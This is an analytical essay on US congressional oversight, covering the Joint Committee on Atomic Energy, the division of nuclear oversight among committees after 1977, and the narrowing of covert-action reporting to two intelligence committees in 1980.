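When Congress rewrote the law in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, it expanded the committee's powers. The Defense Department had to keep the committee fully informed about military uses of atomic energy, and every other agency had to answer its requests on the subject. The committee could also classify information it produced, which helped it control who else saw that information. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) mentioned briefings from the State Department and the CIA in a pamphlet about its work.

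The JCAE's power over the commission's program grew more slowly. The 1946 act had authorized the commission's spending permanently, so the JCAE had no annual bill to write. From 1954, the commission needed the JCAE's authorization for new construction and land purchases. Congress widened the requirement in 1957 and extended it in 1963 to everything the commission did, including day-to-day operations. By then the JCAE was reviewing the entire budget each year.

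The committee also had the right to examine certain decisions before they took effect. This began in 1951 with a 30-day wait before the commission could share secret atomic data with another country. By 1974, the law set waiting periods for many other actions, counted only while Congress was in session. The table lists some of them.

| Proposed action | Waiting period |
|---|---|
| Agreement with another country on civilian atomic energy | 30 days |
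| Adding a substance to the legal list of special nuclear materials | 30 days |
| Guaranteed government price for plutonium made by licensed companies | 45 days |
| Arrangement for a demonstration power reactor that Congress had not already authorized | 45 days |
| Agreement with an ally on military uses | 60 days, during which Congress could reject it |

Most of these provisions gave the committee time to object but not the formal power to stop the action. That was usually enough, because the commission regularly needed the JCAE's help and was unlikely to defy it. The committee could also waive many of the waiting periods, and often did. The legislative veto, which let Congress reject an executive decision without passing a law, lasted until the Supreme Court struck it down in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983.

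### The money it never controlled

The JCAE could decide what the commission was allowed to build, but the Appropriations Committees decided how much money the commission got. In 1951, the Senate allowed up to three JCAE senators to sit ex officio with its Appropriations Committee when that committee considered atomic energy. House Appropriations repeatedly refused requests from the JCAE's House members for the same arrangement. Green and Rosenthal called the relationship between the two committees "stormy," and observers reported that the appropriators regarded the JCAE as an "irresponsible newcomer."

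In its early years, the JCAE generally defended the commission against critics in Congress, especially those on House Appropriations. During one budget fight, the committee won a compromise acceptable to the commission only by keeping the Senate in session until dawn, a day before Congress was due to adjourn.

House Appropriations came closest to being an unfriendly second overseer, although it lacked the JCAE's access to secret data. If Congress had let the JCAE appropriate as well as authorize, the program would have faced one fewer set of questions each year. It is harder to judge whether those questions were good enough to justify the delay. The appropriators might have caught waste, but they were poorly placed to notice an unsafe reactor design or a mistaken weapons policy.

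### What the committee achieved

In 1961, about halfway through the JCAE's existence, Green and Rosenthal judged it "probably the most powerful congressional committee in the history of the nation." They had seen the committee's rise, but they wrote both this and their 1963 book, *Government of the Atom*, before the disputes over commercial reactors that damaged its reputation.

According to The Spectator (1967), a British magazine, the committee took three years to become "informed and influential," despite its strong legal position. Green and Rosenthal likewise found it fairly passive from 1947 to 1949. In late 1949 it began urging a cautious commission to expand its programs.

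The hydrogen bomb was the most important of these. The commission's scientific advisers had opposed a crash program to build it, but the JCAE backed the project strongly. The committee also supported nuclear submarines against resistance inside the Navy. The political scientist H. L. Nieburg wrote in 1962 that it had received credit for the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and for saving the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, from hostile admirals. Truman made the decision on the bomb, so the committee can only have influenced it. Still, these cases are good evidence that a small group of legislators could master a secret technical subject and push the executive branch into action. They are weaker evidence that such a group could find faults in a program, because in both cases the committee was asking for more of the program it oversaw.

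The dispute with Lewis Strauss is a better test. Strauss, a retired admiral, became chair of the commission in 1953 and also advised President Eisenhower on atomic energy. He won the commission some independence, then withheld information from the JCAE, arguing that sharing it would compromise his confidential advice to the president. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico led the opposition. He believed that Congress should take part in the work of executive agencies. His other grievances included Strauss's refusal to defend the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer against accusations of disloyalty.

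Strauss declined another term in 1958. The JCAE's senators held the hearings on nominees to the commission, and they approved his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared the committee's view of how the commission should operate. The committee was able to enforce its right to information, but this took several years, a determined senator and control over the next appointment, and it would have been harder for a committee without a role in confirmations.

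The outcome also went well beyond access to information. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* recounts that McCone then worked with the JCAE to develop and manage programs, even when this meant opposing the president's budget policy. Power Magazine describes the commission using the committee as protection against the White House. The two seem to have cooperated this closely after 1958 both because the committee had prevailed over the commission and because the commission had gained a patron.

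The JCAE was efficient at passing bills. From 1958 to 1977, only four of its annual authorization bills needed a conference between the chambers, those for fiscal years 1958, 1959, 1962 and 1963. Members rarely amended its proposals on the floor, and the committee and the commission settled most of their differences before a bill appeared. But one would expect fewer conferences when one committee writes both chambers' bills. Their rarity shows that the design avoided delay, but it is much weaker evidence that the bills were wise.

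There is a stronger case that the JCAE was effective at the wrong things than that it was ineffective. A senior Republican Senate aide disputed the committee's reputation in 2004, telling Roll Call that it "wasn't really that effective," but the article gives no example, and the Strauss affair is hard to reconcile with that claim.

### Overseer and promoter

Green and Rosenthal thought the essence of the JCAE was its "positive sense of mission," more than its unusual joint structure. Its members wanted the country to develop atomic energy, and they disregarded budget ceilings that stood in the way. In its 1974 pamphlet, the committee listed programs it had "expedited and supported," including the hydrogen bomb, naval reactors, atomic power stations, an advanced "breeder" reactor and the preservation of food with radiation.

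The committee's membership was consistent with this enthusiasm. The Manhattan Project had built its main sites in Tennessee, Washington and New Mexico. In 1974, those three states had six of the Senate's 100 members but three of the JCAE's nine senators, and two of its nine representatives. Weingast and Marshall's theory predicts this pattern, with members seeking power over programs that matter at home. The pattern doesn't prove what motivated them, and Green and Rosenthal believed that the spread of seats across regions kept any one group of states from dominating. But a regional balance among supporters of atomic energy would not have produced many skeptics.

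Promotion became a more serious problem once private companies were running reactors near towns. The commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety, and critics argued that these duties conflicted. The JCAE might have forced the commission to confront this conflict, but it had a similar one itself. In 1976, the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry." Common Cause was campaigning against the committee's methods, so its language was hardly neutral, but the committee's own list of achievements and its early habit of defending the commission give the charge some support. By the 1970s, some JCAE members were also worried about safety, and the old consensus was breaking down.

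Secrecy did more direct damage to other committees. Stuart Symington, a Missouri senator and former secretary of the Air Force, had spent 18 years on the Armed Services Committee. According to a 1973 press account quoted by the Congressional Research Service, he did not know how many atomic weapons the military had, where they were or how the Pentagon bought them. When he led a Foreign Relations subcommittee, the military refused to tell the subcommittee where atomic weapons were stationed overseas. He learned the answers only after joining the JCAE in 1971.

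Putting members of other committees on the JCAE had evidently not solved this problem. Senators from Armed Services regularly sat on the JCAE too, yet their colleague Symington remained uninformed. Shared membership helps only if the rules let members take information back to their other committee, or at least use it to warn that committee that something is wrong. Foreign Relations needed to know where the weapons were to judge the risks of American agreements with allies, but it could not get an answer even though it had the jurisdiction to ask.

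As a member of the JCAE, Symington was shocked by how close it was to the commission and the Pentagon. He objected in particular to what he considered the "most unbelievable influence" of Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program. Some committee staff seemed to be working closely with Rickover's supporters to promote ships and submarines that would cost billions of dollars. The committee's alliance with Rickover may have helped Congress overcome admirals who were too slow to accept a useful technology, as with the *Nautilus*, but it would also make it difficult to ask him whether the next submarine was worth the money.

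Despite his criticism, Symington chaired the committee's subcommittee on military applications by 1974. A single committee can include dissenters if its leaders appoint them, but a senator who joins to find out what the committee knows is a poor substitute for a second committee with the right to ask for that information.

Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the JCAE, raised a different problem in a 1960 speech. He said members of the committee and the commission had only "a shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to whom, and he wanted the law to settle it. The committee and the commission might each blame the other for a bad policy, with some justification. This weakens the argument that having one committee makes responsibility clear. Colleagues could easily identify the committee in charge of atomic energy, but they could less easily tell whether it had made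 a particular decision or had merely failed to stop it.

The rest of Congress also had less to choose from. Two separate committees might have written competing bills for members to compare, but the JCAE offered both chambers one bill, usually with one report that its members had worked to make acceptable to everyone. Green and Rosenthal found that the committee and the executive branch often settled important questions in private negotiations before any public debate, and that few members of Congress outside the committee knew much about the program or cared strongly about it. The JCAE's opponents therefore started with less information and no alternative bill.

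Nearly three decades after its creation, the committee recognized part of this problem and decided that its colleagues could use regular reports. A file in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library describes a bill, S. 3802, that would have required the committee to report every year on nuclear weapons and international atomic affairs. Hosmer said the aim was to ensure that all members were "adequately informed," though he maintained that plenty of information was already available.

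### Structure or personalities

The committee's history gives reasons to doubt that another JCAE would behave like the first. From 1947 to 1949 it already had its members, exclusive jurisdiction, staff and right to information, but it used them cautiously. It became more assertive late in 1949, before Congress gave it the powers of 1951 and 1954. By late 1949 McMahon had returned as chair, the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb, and Washington was arguing over the hydrogen bomb. Any of these could have caused the change, but they happened too close together to separate their effects.

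The committee's formal powers mattered, but their effect also depended on whom the committee faced. The commission resisted it under Strauss and cooperated under McCone. In 1973 a new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganized the commission's staff, even though the JCAE was used to having the final say on such changes. Some committee members were annoyed, others admired Ray, and the reorganization went ahead. The committee nearly always prevailed when it was united, but a commission chair with support among the commissioners could beat a divided committee. Nieburg thought the committee's success depended on presidents who were unable or unwilling to resist its claims.

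Partisanship doesn't explain the pattern well either. The worst conflict, from 1955 to 1958, came when Democrats controlled Congress and Eisenhower, a Republican, was president, but the same was true of the calmer years that followed, up to 1960. The change from Strauss to McCone is a more plausible explanation, though it rests on one pair of officials.

The JCAE is only one case, so it cannot isolate the effect of committee structure. That would require comparing several similar secret programs, some under a single committee and some under several, with different leaders and different levels of public interest. The JCAE's subject also unusually favored committee power, because most members of Congress found atomic energy too technical to challenge. Another committee with the same legal rights might receive much less deference on a subject that more members thought they understood.

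The JCAE never faced a divided Congress, because the same party controlled the House and the Senate throughout its life. If Republicans had controlled one chamber and Democrats the other, and each majority had taken the five seats the law allowed, the committee would have had nine Republicans and nine Democrats. Since it needed ten votes to act, either party could have blocked any bill or report by staying united. Members might have compromised, as they had long tried to do, or the one committee that held almost all of Congress's power over atomic energy might have been unable to use it.

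## What happened when nuclear oversight was dispersed after 1977

Between 1974 and 1977, Congress broke up the JCAE and gave its work to ten committees, five in each chamber. Because much of the law and many of the laboratories stayed the same, this is the closest American history comes to a before-and-after comparison of one committee with several. The comparison is imperfect because many of the members who broke up the committee had already turned against its policies.

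### How Congress took the committee apart

The House was the first chamber to weaken the JCAE's authority. In 1974 a select committee under Richard Bolling of Missouri, which was reviewing the whole committee system, recommended taking civilian nuclear power away from the JCAE. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House instead voted on October 8 to give its Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs the job of "reviewing and studying" non-military nuclear energy, including waste disposal. Interior could now investigate the subject, but the JCAE still received the bills.

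Three days later, President Ford signed a law that split the Atomic Energy Commission in two. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated reactors, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons production. Congress had separated promotion from regulation in the executive branch, but one committee, the JCAE, still oversaw both. Some of its members wanted to turn it into a joint committee on all energy, and others resisted.

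Committees often lose jurisdiction gradually in this way. King (1994) studied four decades of hearings by the House Commerce Committee and argued that committees gain jurisdiction mainly through precedents about who receives which bill, and much less through formal reforms. Committees can also use hearings to expand their jurisdiction, because chamber rules restrict hearings less than bills. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, proposed that ambitious chairs hold hearings on subjects they don't control in order to claim those subjects later. Interior after 1974 fits that description well.

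By 1976 critics in both parties and at Common Cause complained that the JCAE listened only to the nuclear industry and had failed to deal with the spread of nuclear technology abroad. Other members of Congress also resented being shut out. *Dems*, a commentary from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), attributes the committee's end partly to frustration with its "stranglehold on nuclear policy matters." By January 1977 Hosmer, Symington and John Pastore of Rhode Island, who had chaired the committee, had all left Congress.

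Accounts give different dates for the abolition of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) because it happened in steps. House Practice's *Joint Committees* (2017), a guide to House procedure, dates it to January 4, 1977, when the House adopted rules that stopped referring bills to the JCAE. A month later, the Senate divided responsibility for atomic energy among its own committees. The Senate passed a bill to abolish the JCAE on March 31. On August 5, the date the Congressional Research Service uses, the House passed an amended version and the Senate accepted it. The bill became law on September 20, according to the legislative history printed with U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-110* (1977).

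For more than eight months, the House sent the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) no bills on atomic energy, although a statute entitled the committee to all of them.

### Where the pieces went

The table shows the main division in 1977, under the two chambers' rules.

| Subject | House committees | Senate committees |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Reactor regulation | Interior; Commerce | Environment and Public Works |
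| Civilian research | Science and Technology | Energy and Natural Resources |
| Waste | Interior; Commerce | Energy and Natural Resources; Environment and Public Works |
| Exports and nonproliferation | International Relations | Foreign Relations; Governmental Affairs |

The Appropriations Committees kept control of the money, so Congress reversed only the other three kinds of consolidation. Because it reversed all three at once, the comparison can't show which of them caused whatever changed after 1977.

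The law that abolished the JCAE also required the Secretary of Energy and the NRC to keep every committee with jurisdiction over their work "fully and currently informed." The Defense and State Departments had the same duty to committees responsible for the national security side. When two committees had a claim to the same JCAE file, each could have a copy. The successor committees could still borrow experts from the agencies, which had been one of the JCAE's most useful powers, but they now had to pay for them and first get written consent from the committee that handled their chamber's administration.

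Congress later consolidated some of this oversight. In 1995 the House moved the Interior Committee's share of reactor regulation to the Commerce Committee, now called Energy and Commerce. In a 2024 law on advanced reactors, Congress defined the "appropriate committees" as only two, Environment and Public Works in the Senate and Energy and Commerce in the House. Reactor regulation now appears to have one lead committee in each chamber rather than dispersed oversight.

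### Civilian nuclear power

Congress held more hearings on nuclear power after the JCAE's decline, in more committees and with more critical witnesses. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones made this one of the main cases in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They called the earlier arrangement a policy monopoly, in which a small set of institutions controlled a subject that most people viewed favorably. They classified press coverage and congressional hearings as favorable or critical in tone. Coverage turned critical around the end of the 1960s, and Congress followed. Opponents who failed to persuade the JCAE took their case to licensing hearings, the courts and other committees.

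In this account, hearings spread to new committees partly because nuclear power's reputation was worsening, and the spread then helped worsen it further by giving critics more places to be heard. The account is plausible, but it makes the 1977 committee structure as much an effect of the worsening reputation as a cause of it. A press report quoted by the Congressional Research Service described the final House vote as showing "the determination of liberals to slow down the development of nuclear energy."

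The number of hearings is also a weak measure by itself. House reforms in the early 1970s gave subcommittees more independence and staff, and the subcommittees held more hearings on many subjects, so some of the growth in nuclear hearings would probably have happened even if the JCAE had survived.

The industry's troubles started too early to blame on dispersal. Growth in demand for electricity slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, and construction costs were rising. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, and they ordered no more for about three decades. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came in March 1979, only eighteen months after the law that abolished the JCAE. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a nonprofit that studies energy policy, describes how the accident led Congress and the NRC's leaders to put safety at existing reactors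 ahead of licensing new ones. If the JCAE had survived, it would have been under great pressure to do the same.

Congress's skepticism of nuclear power faded while several committees still shared oversight, which suggests that having several committees did not cause it. By the mid-1990s, the NRC's overseers were pressing it to give reactor owners more latitude. In July 2025, Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri opened a House Oversight Committee hearing by announcing "a new age for nuclear power" and praising President Trump's orders to reduce regulation. In January 2026, Republican leaders of the House energy subcommittee suggested that their hearing could lead to laws helping the industry, according to E&E News' *Takeaways from the House's big nuclear hearing*. Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey warned that Democrats might object to such laws because of turmoil at the NRC.

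Pallone's warning shows that a senior member with jurisdiction was openly willing to hold up a nuclear bill, which was rare under the JCAE. But the general direction of Congress seems to have followed public opinion, energy prices and the party in power more closely than the number of committees.

### Exports and waste

The first big nuclear law after the breakup was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. It generally required countries that bought American reactor fuel to accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities, and it gave Congress a say over some exports. Senators outside the JCAE, including Abraham Ribicoff, Charles Percy and John Glenn, had been pressing for tighter export rules since the mid-1970s. The House approved its bill by 411 votes to 0 and the Senate by 88 to 3, so having several committees evidently didn't prevent Congress from acting.

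Dispersal doesn't fully explain the law, however. India had tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and President Carter also wanted a law. Given such lopsided votes, the joint committee might have produced a similar bill, but it might also have written a weaker one because it had a record of encouraging nuclear technology.

The effect of separating the chambers was clearer in the act's first major test, in 1980. The NRC refused to approve uranium fuel for India's Tarapur power station because India didn't accept full inspections, and Carter overruled it. The House voted 298 to 98 to block the shipment, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow it. Because the act required both chambers to object, Carter's decision stood and India got the fuel. The JCAE would normally have given members of both chambers a single recommendation,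 but without it they argued in public and the chambers reached opposite decisions.

Nuclear waste policy best supports the view that dispersal made Congress ineffective. Several committees in each chamber had a claim to the subject, and Congress took until the end of 1982 to pass the Nuclear Waste Policy Act, which set up a process for choosing a permanent burial site. Five years later, Congress cut that process short by choosing Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study. Senator Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, who steered that decision through a budget bill, chaired both the Senate's energy committee and the appropriations subcommittee that funded the program. In effect, he had recreated a combined committee for this one issue. He got a quick decision, but Nevada never accepted it, and Congress later stopped funding the project without repealing the law that had chosen the site.

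The country still has no permanent repository for spent reactor fuel. In January 2026, a bipartisan group of specialists proposed that reactor owners form a corporation to dispose of the fuel, along with waste from weapons production (Barber, 2026, *Panel of experts seek new entity to handle nuclear waste*).

But the JCAE hadn't solved the waste problem in its thirty years either. Under its oversight, the Atomic Energy Commission chose a salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, and gave it up in 1972 after state officials and geologists objected. Any site will anger its neighbors under any committee design, though having more committees probably gave opponents more chances to delay.

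### The weapons programs

The Armed Services Committees took over the secret half of the JCAE's work, authorizing nuclear weapons, and the new Department of Energy took over making them. The energy and water appropriations bill funds the warheads, which compete with dams and river projects for money, while the defense bill funds the missiles and bombers that carry them.

Representative John Garamendi (2026) argues in *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* that dispersed oversight lets in more points of view and gives more people the chance to say no, but that each committee sees only its own part and some questions belong to none of them. Garamendi, a California Democrat and a critic of current nuclear spending, also points to a persistent gap between what the authorizers approve and what the appropriators provide.

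That gap was very wide in 2026. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for warheads, asked for $32.80 billion for fiscal year 2027, 29 percent more than the year before. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) compares the committees' responses as of July.

| Committee | Amount in its bill | Compared with the request |
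|---|---|---|
| House Armed Services | $32.80 billion | About the same |
| Senate Armed Services | $32.31 billion | About the same, by the committee's own accounting |
| House Appropriations | $27.07 billion | $5.73 billion less |

This dispute resembled those of the JCAE era, when the committee's members also tended to support the program's budget and House Appropriations also questioned it. The division between authorizing and appropriating committees, which Congress did not change in 1977, seems to have mattered more here than the division of subjects among committees. The appropriators' lower figure doesn't prove that they examined the program more closely, though. They have to fit warheads and water projects under one spending limit, and that alone could explain part of the cut.

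The hearings on this budget give a rough idea of what several overseers add. Most of the extra questioning was repetition, but one committee raised an issue the others had apparently passed over. NNSA officials appeared at five hearings in four weeks, before all four committees, and members asked about producing plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, at every one. According to the Congressional Research Service's summaries, only the Senate appropriators pressed officials about cuts to the nonproliferation budget and staff. The agency had proposed taking $194 million from nonproliferation programs such as securing nuclear material abroad.

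The two Armed Services Committees also wrote different bills, which gave members a choice the JCAE never offered. The House version would set a goal of at least 180 pits a year by 2050. The Senate version has no such goal, but it would withhold some of the NNSA administrator's travel money until the agency reached milestones at two delayed facilities.

More committees have not made Congress more skeptical of nuclear weapons. Garamendi cites the political scientist James Lindsay's finding that members of the defense committees were consistently more hawkish than Congress as a whole from 1969 to 1988. At a May 2026 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), an opening statement accused officials of failing to comply with a law and argued that the country couldn't afford to give up "credible, flexible response options." This was real oversight of whether officials obey Congress,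 but like much of the JCAE's oversight, it also pushed the executive branch to build more.

In Lindsay's account, Congress seldom challenged presidents on nuclear weapons for three decades after the Second World War, then fought them in the 1970s and 1980s over the B-1 bomber, the MX missile and missile defense. Lindsay attributes the change to the loss of trust in presidents after the Vietnam War. That explanation fits better than the JCAE's loss of power at about the same time, because oversight of these weapons hadn't changed hands. The JCAE had overseen warheads, while the Armed Services Committees had overseen bombers and missiles all along.

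Oversight by several committees can also depend on a few people. In 2007, Representative Ellen Tauscher, who chaired the House subcommittee on nuclear forces, said she was used to debating "the same handful of Members." Garamendi says that the few members who take an interest hear mostly from the same military institutions. This is the shared blind spot described earlier, and Garamendi thinks it contributed to the trouble with Sentinel, a new land-based missile. Officials estimated its cost at $77.7 billion in 2020 and $140.9 billion in 2024. They had planned to reuse existing silos but then found that they needed new ones. By law, reports on such programs go to all four defense committees, but in Garamendi's view, Congress still did not question the Air Force's early assumptions closely enough.

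### What the official reviews found

In 1999, after a series of security and management failures, Congress tried to fix the weapons program by reorganizing the executive branch again. It created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency inside the Energy Department. In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which stores bomb-grade uranium. Congress then appointed an advisory panel led by Norman Augustine, a former aerospace executive, and Admiral Richard Mies, a former commander of the country's nuclear forces.

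Augustine and Mies (2014), the panel's chairs, told the Senate in *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* that the "NNSA experiment" had failed. They blamed both confused authority within the department and inattention by successive presidents and Congresses since the end of the Cold War. Mies (2016), in *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, said that nuclear weapons had become "orphans in both the Executive and Legislative branches."

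The panel wanted Congress to unify its oversight but did not ask for a new JCAE. It proposed that the committees share more information, that authorizers and appropriators coordinate better, and that the Secretary of Energy testify every year before four committees on the state of the weapons program. It also wanted Congress to divide the budget into fewer separately controlled lines so managers could move money where they needed it. That would make the program easier to run but reduce the committees' detailed control over it.

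The panel traced the neglect to the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet threat had gone but the committees were much the same. If dispersal had caused the neglect, it should have appeared soon after 1977, more than a decade earlier. Conditions then improved without a new committee structure. The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) found more trust and clearer responsibilities than in 2014, though the reviewers called the progress "fragile." They credited mainly new leadership, policies and cost reviews at the NNSA, and they asked the Armed Services Committees and the appropriators to keep following up.

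Dispersal let the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which had no stake in the defense budget, investigate the weapons laboratories. At a 2016 hearing, published as *DOE for the 21st Century* (2017), Representative Tim Murphy said the creation of the NNSA had not improved oversight or accountability. The year before, his subcommittee had examined a roughly $500 million accident involving radioactive waste from Los Alamos. Under the JCAE, no outside committee had a comparable right to information about the laboratories. But Representative Diana DeGette, in her twentieth year on the subcommittee, said at the same hearing that "the long view doesn't improve the situation." The subcommittee had spent years documenting missing secrets and mismanaged projects, and many of the same problems had returned. The subcommittee could find faults, but it didn't write the NNSA's annual authorization or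 its budget.

The effect of the breakup is easiest to establish for access to information, because the law that abolished the joint committee changed the access rules directly. The military had refused to tell Symington's Foreign Relations subcommittee where American weapons were stationed overseas. After 1977, the subcommittee would have had a much stronger legal claim to that information. Such a claim is still difficult to use. Garamendi notes that House rules keep members' personal staff from holding some of the clearances they need to attend nuclear briefings. In April 2025, Congress's auditors finished a classified report that found the Air Force could keep its existing missiles longer, but they didn't release a public version until September, after the House Armed Services Committee had finished its bill for the year.

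## Covert action reports, from eight committees to two

In 1980, three years after it finished spreading nuclear oversight across ten committees, Congress cut the number of committees entitled to reports on covert action from eight to two, one in each chamber. It kept the chambers' oversight separate and did not change who controlled the money, so the case mainly tests the effect of restricting information, which is one kind of consolidation. That effect is hard to isolate because the same law also changed what presidents had to report and when.

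### Informal oversight before 1974

For most of the CIA's first three decades, no law required it to tell Congress about a covert action. Small groups from the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees of each chamber oversaw the agency. According to a CIA paper on the period, directors told senior members about large operations at about the time they began, as a courtesy rather than for formal review. *The Agency and the Hill* (Snider, 2008) estimates that only ten or twelve members had access to agency information at any one time. The few staff who helped them also had other duties.

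Snider, a former CIA inspector general, found no conclusive record that these groups were formally briefed on any specific operation between 1948 and early 1961. Those years include the coups the CIA organized in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. He thinks the groups' leaders probably heard about both coups informally, but the surviving records are too sparse to prove it. Senior members often urged directors to undertake more covert action.

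Members who did receive a briefing could do little with it. In March 1961, CIA director Allen Dulles told the House Armed Services group that about 1,000 Cuban exiles were training to invade Cuba. Several members asked how so small a force could beat Cuba's 200,000 soldiers. Dulles was counting on the invasion to set off a general uprising. The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in April, no uprising followed, and Cuban forces defeated them within days. The members had asked the right question, but they had no independent way to check Dulles's answer and no formal say in the decision.

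### What Hughes-Ryan required

This system broke down over Chile. In 1970, President Nixon ordered the CIA to keep Salvador Allende, a Marxist, from becoming Chile's president, first through propaganda and political payments and then by encouraging a military coup. Snider found no sign that the agency told any of its overseers about either effort. In April 1974, director William Colby described the first effort to the House Armed Services group, but he told only the group's chair, Lucien Nedzi, about the coup attempt. Representative Michael Harrington of Massachusetts, who was not a member of the group, used a House rule to read the transcript. By Snider's account, Harrington then described its contents to the press.

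Some members responded with bills to abolish or drastically limit covert action. In December 1974, Congress instead passed the more modest Hughes-Ryan Amendment, named for Senator Harold Hughes and Representative Leo Ryan. It barred the CIA from spending money on a covert action until the president had personally found the action "important to the national security." The president also had to report the action's "description and scope" to the appropriate committees "in a timely fashion," which did not necessarily mean beforehand.

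The amendment named the Senate Foreign Relations and House Foreign Affairs Committees as recipients. Officials interpreted the other appropriate committees to be Armed Services and Appropriations in each chamber, for a total of six.

The new recipients soon influenced a covert action in Angola. In July 1975, President Ford signed a finding that increased American support for two groups fighting a Soviet-backed movement there, and all six committees were entitled to a briefing. Senator Dick Clark of Iowa, a member of Foreign Relations, then traveled to Africa and learned that South Africa's apartheid government was supporting one of the same groups. He came to doubt that the CIA had told him everything about its role and proposed cutting off the money. Ford signed the ban in February 1976. It was the first time Congress had ended a covert action by refusing to fund it.

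Clark's committee had not been one of the CIA's regular overseers before Hughes-Ryan. Its members had their own reasons to worry about an alliance with South Africa, and Clark had a source of information besides the agency's briefings. This is the best evidence in the case for wider reporting, and it depends more on who the additional recipients were than on their number.

### How two new committees made eight

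Investigations led by Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike in 1975 and 1976 prompted both chambers to create permanent intelligence committees. The Senate voted 72 to 22 for its committee in May 1976, and the House voted 227 to 171 for its own in July 1977. The Congressional Research Service describes the aim as consolidating a fragmented system. Senators could serve on their committee for at most eight years and representatives for six, so that the agencies would have less time to win them over and more members would learn the subject. Some liberal House Democrats voted against their chamber's committee because they expected a return to secret oversight by an elite few.

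The six older committees kept their right to covert action reports, so eight committees now received them. CIA officials considered this unworkable and almost immediately asked the two intelligence committees to become the only recipients.

Part of their complaint was about what Hughes-Ryan required for each operation, and had little to do with the number of committees. The amendment required a presidential finding and a report for every operation, and the CIA had been running hundreds of small ones. In September 1978, the agency's deputy director, Frank Carlucci, told the House intelligence committee that the CIA's capability for covert action was "moribund as a consequence of Hughes-Ryan." Later that year, the agency and the two intelligence committees agreed that a president could sign general findings to cover routine, low-risk work. This dealt with much of the problem even though the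 reports still went to eight committees.

### How many people knew

The rest of the complaint was about leaks. A former staff director of Foreign Relations told an interviewer that Hughes-Ryan briefings were oral and often cursory. Only the chair, the senior minority member and one or two staff heard them, and they could not tell anyone else.

The table gives an estimate of how many people in Congress had access, assuming the other older committees followed the same practice. It includes two members and up to two staff for each of the six older committees. For the intelligence committees, it includes all 28 members and the roughly 70 staff hired within two years of the committees' creation, though many of those staff probably never saw a finding.

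| Recipients | Members | Staff, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Informal groups, before 1974 | 10–12 | A few |
| Six committees, from 1974 | 12 | 12 |
| Eight committees, late 1970s | 40 | 82 |
| Two committees, from 1980 | 28 | 70 |
| Gang of Eight | 8 | None |

On these figures, going from eight committees to two reduced the number of people with access from 122 to 98, about a fifth. If each person had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak, by the formula given earlier, was 11.5 percent before the change and 9.3 percent after. The intelligence committees, which the CIA wanted to keep, accounted for most of the people with access.

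The estimate could be too high or too low. Some members sat on two of the eight committees, which would lower the first figure. But Foreign Relations held closed hearings on Angola for more than its two leaders. If every committee had done that, the total would have been far higher, since House Foreign Affairs alone had 34 members.

### Whether Congress leaked

Several disclosures had embarrassed the CIA by 1980. The table lists the most famous ones and what is known about the source of each.

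| Disclosure | Apparent source |
|---|---|
| Money and propaganda against Allende, 1974 | Harrington, from a classified House transcript |
| Colby's testimony on arms for Angola, 1975 | Someone with access to a closed Foreign Relations hearing |
| The Pike committee's final report, 1976 | Unknown |
| Names of hundreds of alleged CIA officers, 1970s | Former CIA officer Philip Agee and his associates |
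| An inside account of the Angola operation, 1978 | Former CIA officer John Stockwell |

Three of the five disclosures involved material from Congress, so the fear of leaks had some basis. But only the Angola testimony came from a committee that was receiving reports under Hughes-Ryan. It appeared in the *New York Times* the day after the hearing, and Snider does not say who leaked it. Harrington got his material under a general House rule, before the amendment existed. Pike's committee was a temporary investigation, and the House never established who gave its report to the journalist Daniel Schorr. So removing the six older committees would have prevented at most one of these disclosures.

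*Intelligence Secrets* (Lyon, 1980), an opinion article in the *Texas Observer*, describes a heated exchange at a Senate hearing in which Stansfield Turner, who led the CIA under President Carter, admitted that he didn't know of a single leak from Capitol Hill. Lyon was sympathetic to strict oversight, but Turner was arguing for fewer recipients of covert action reports and had good reason to mention a leak if he could prove one. His answer is hard to reconcile with the Angola hearing, unless he meant only leaks that investigators had traced.

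The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also defended its own record in its report on the bill, *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980), saying it had obtained sensitive information several times over five years "without any unauthorized disclosure." But the committee was not a neutral judge of its own discretion, and some leaks may have gone undetected.

The CIA's secret war in Laos also suggests that a fairly large group can keep a secret. More than 50 senators received information about the program while it was running. It began in 1962, and Senator Stuart Symington, who had known about it for years, did not publicly call it "a secret war" until 1971, after a Senate staff report had explicitly acknowledged the agency's role. But most of those senators may have kept quiet because they supported the program, and they might have been less discreet about one they opposed.

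### The case for wide reporting

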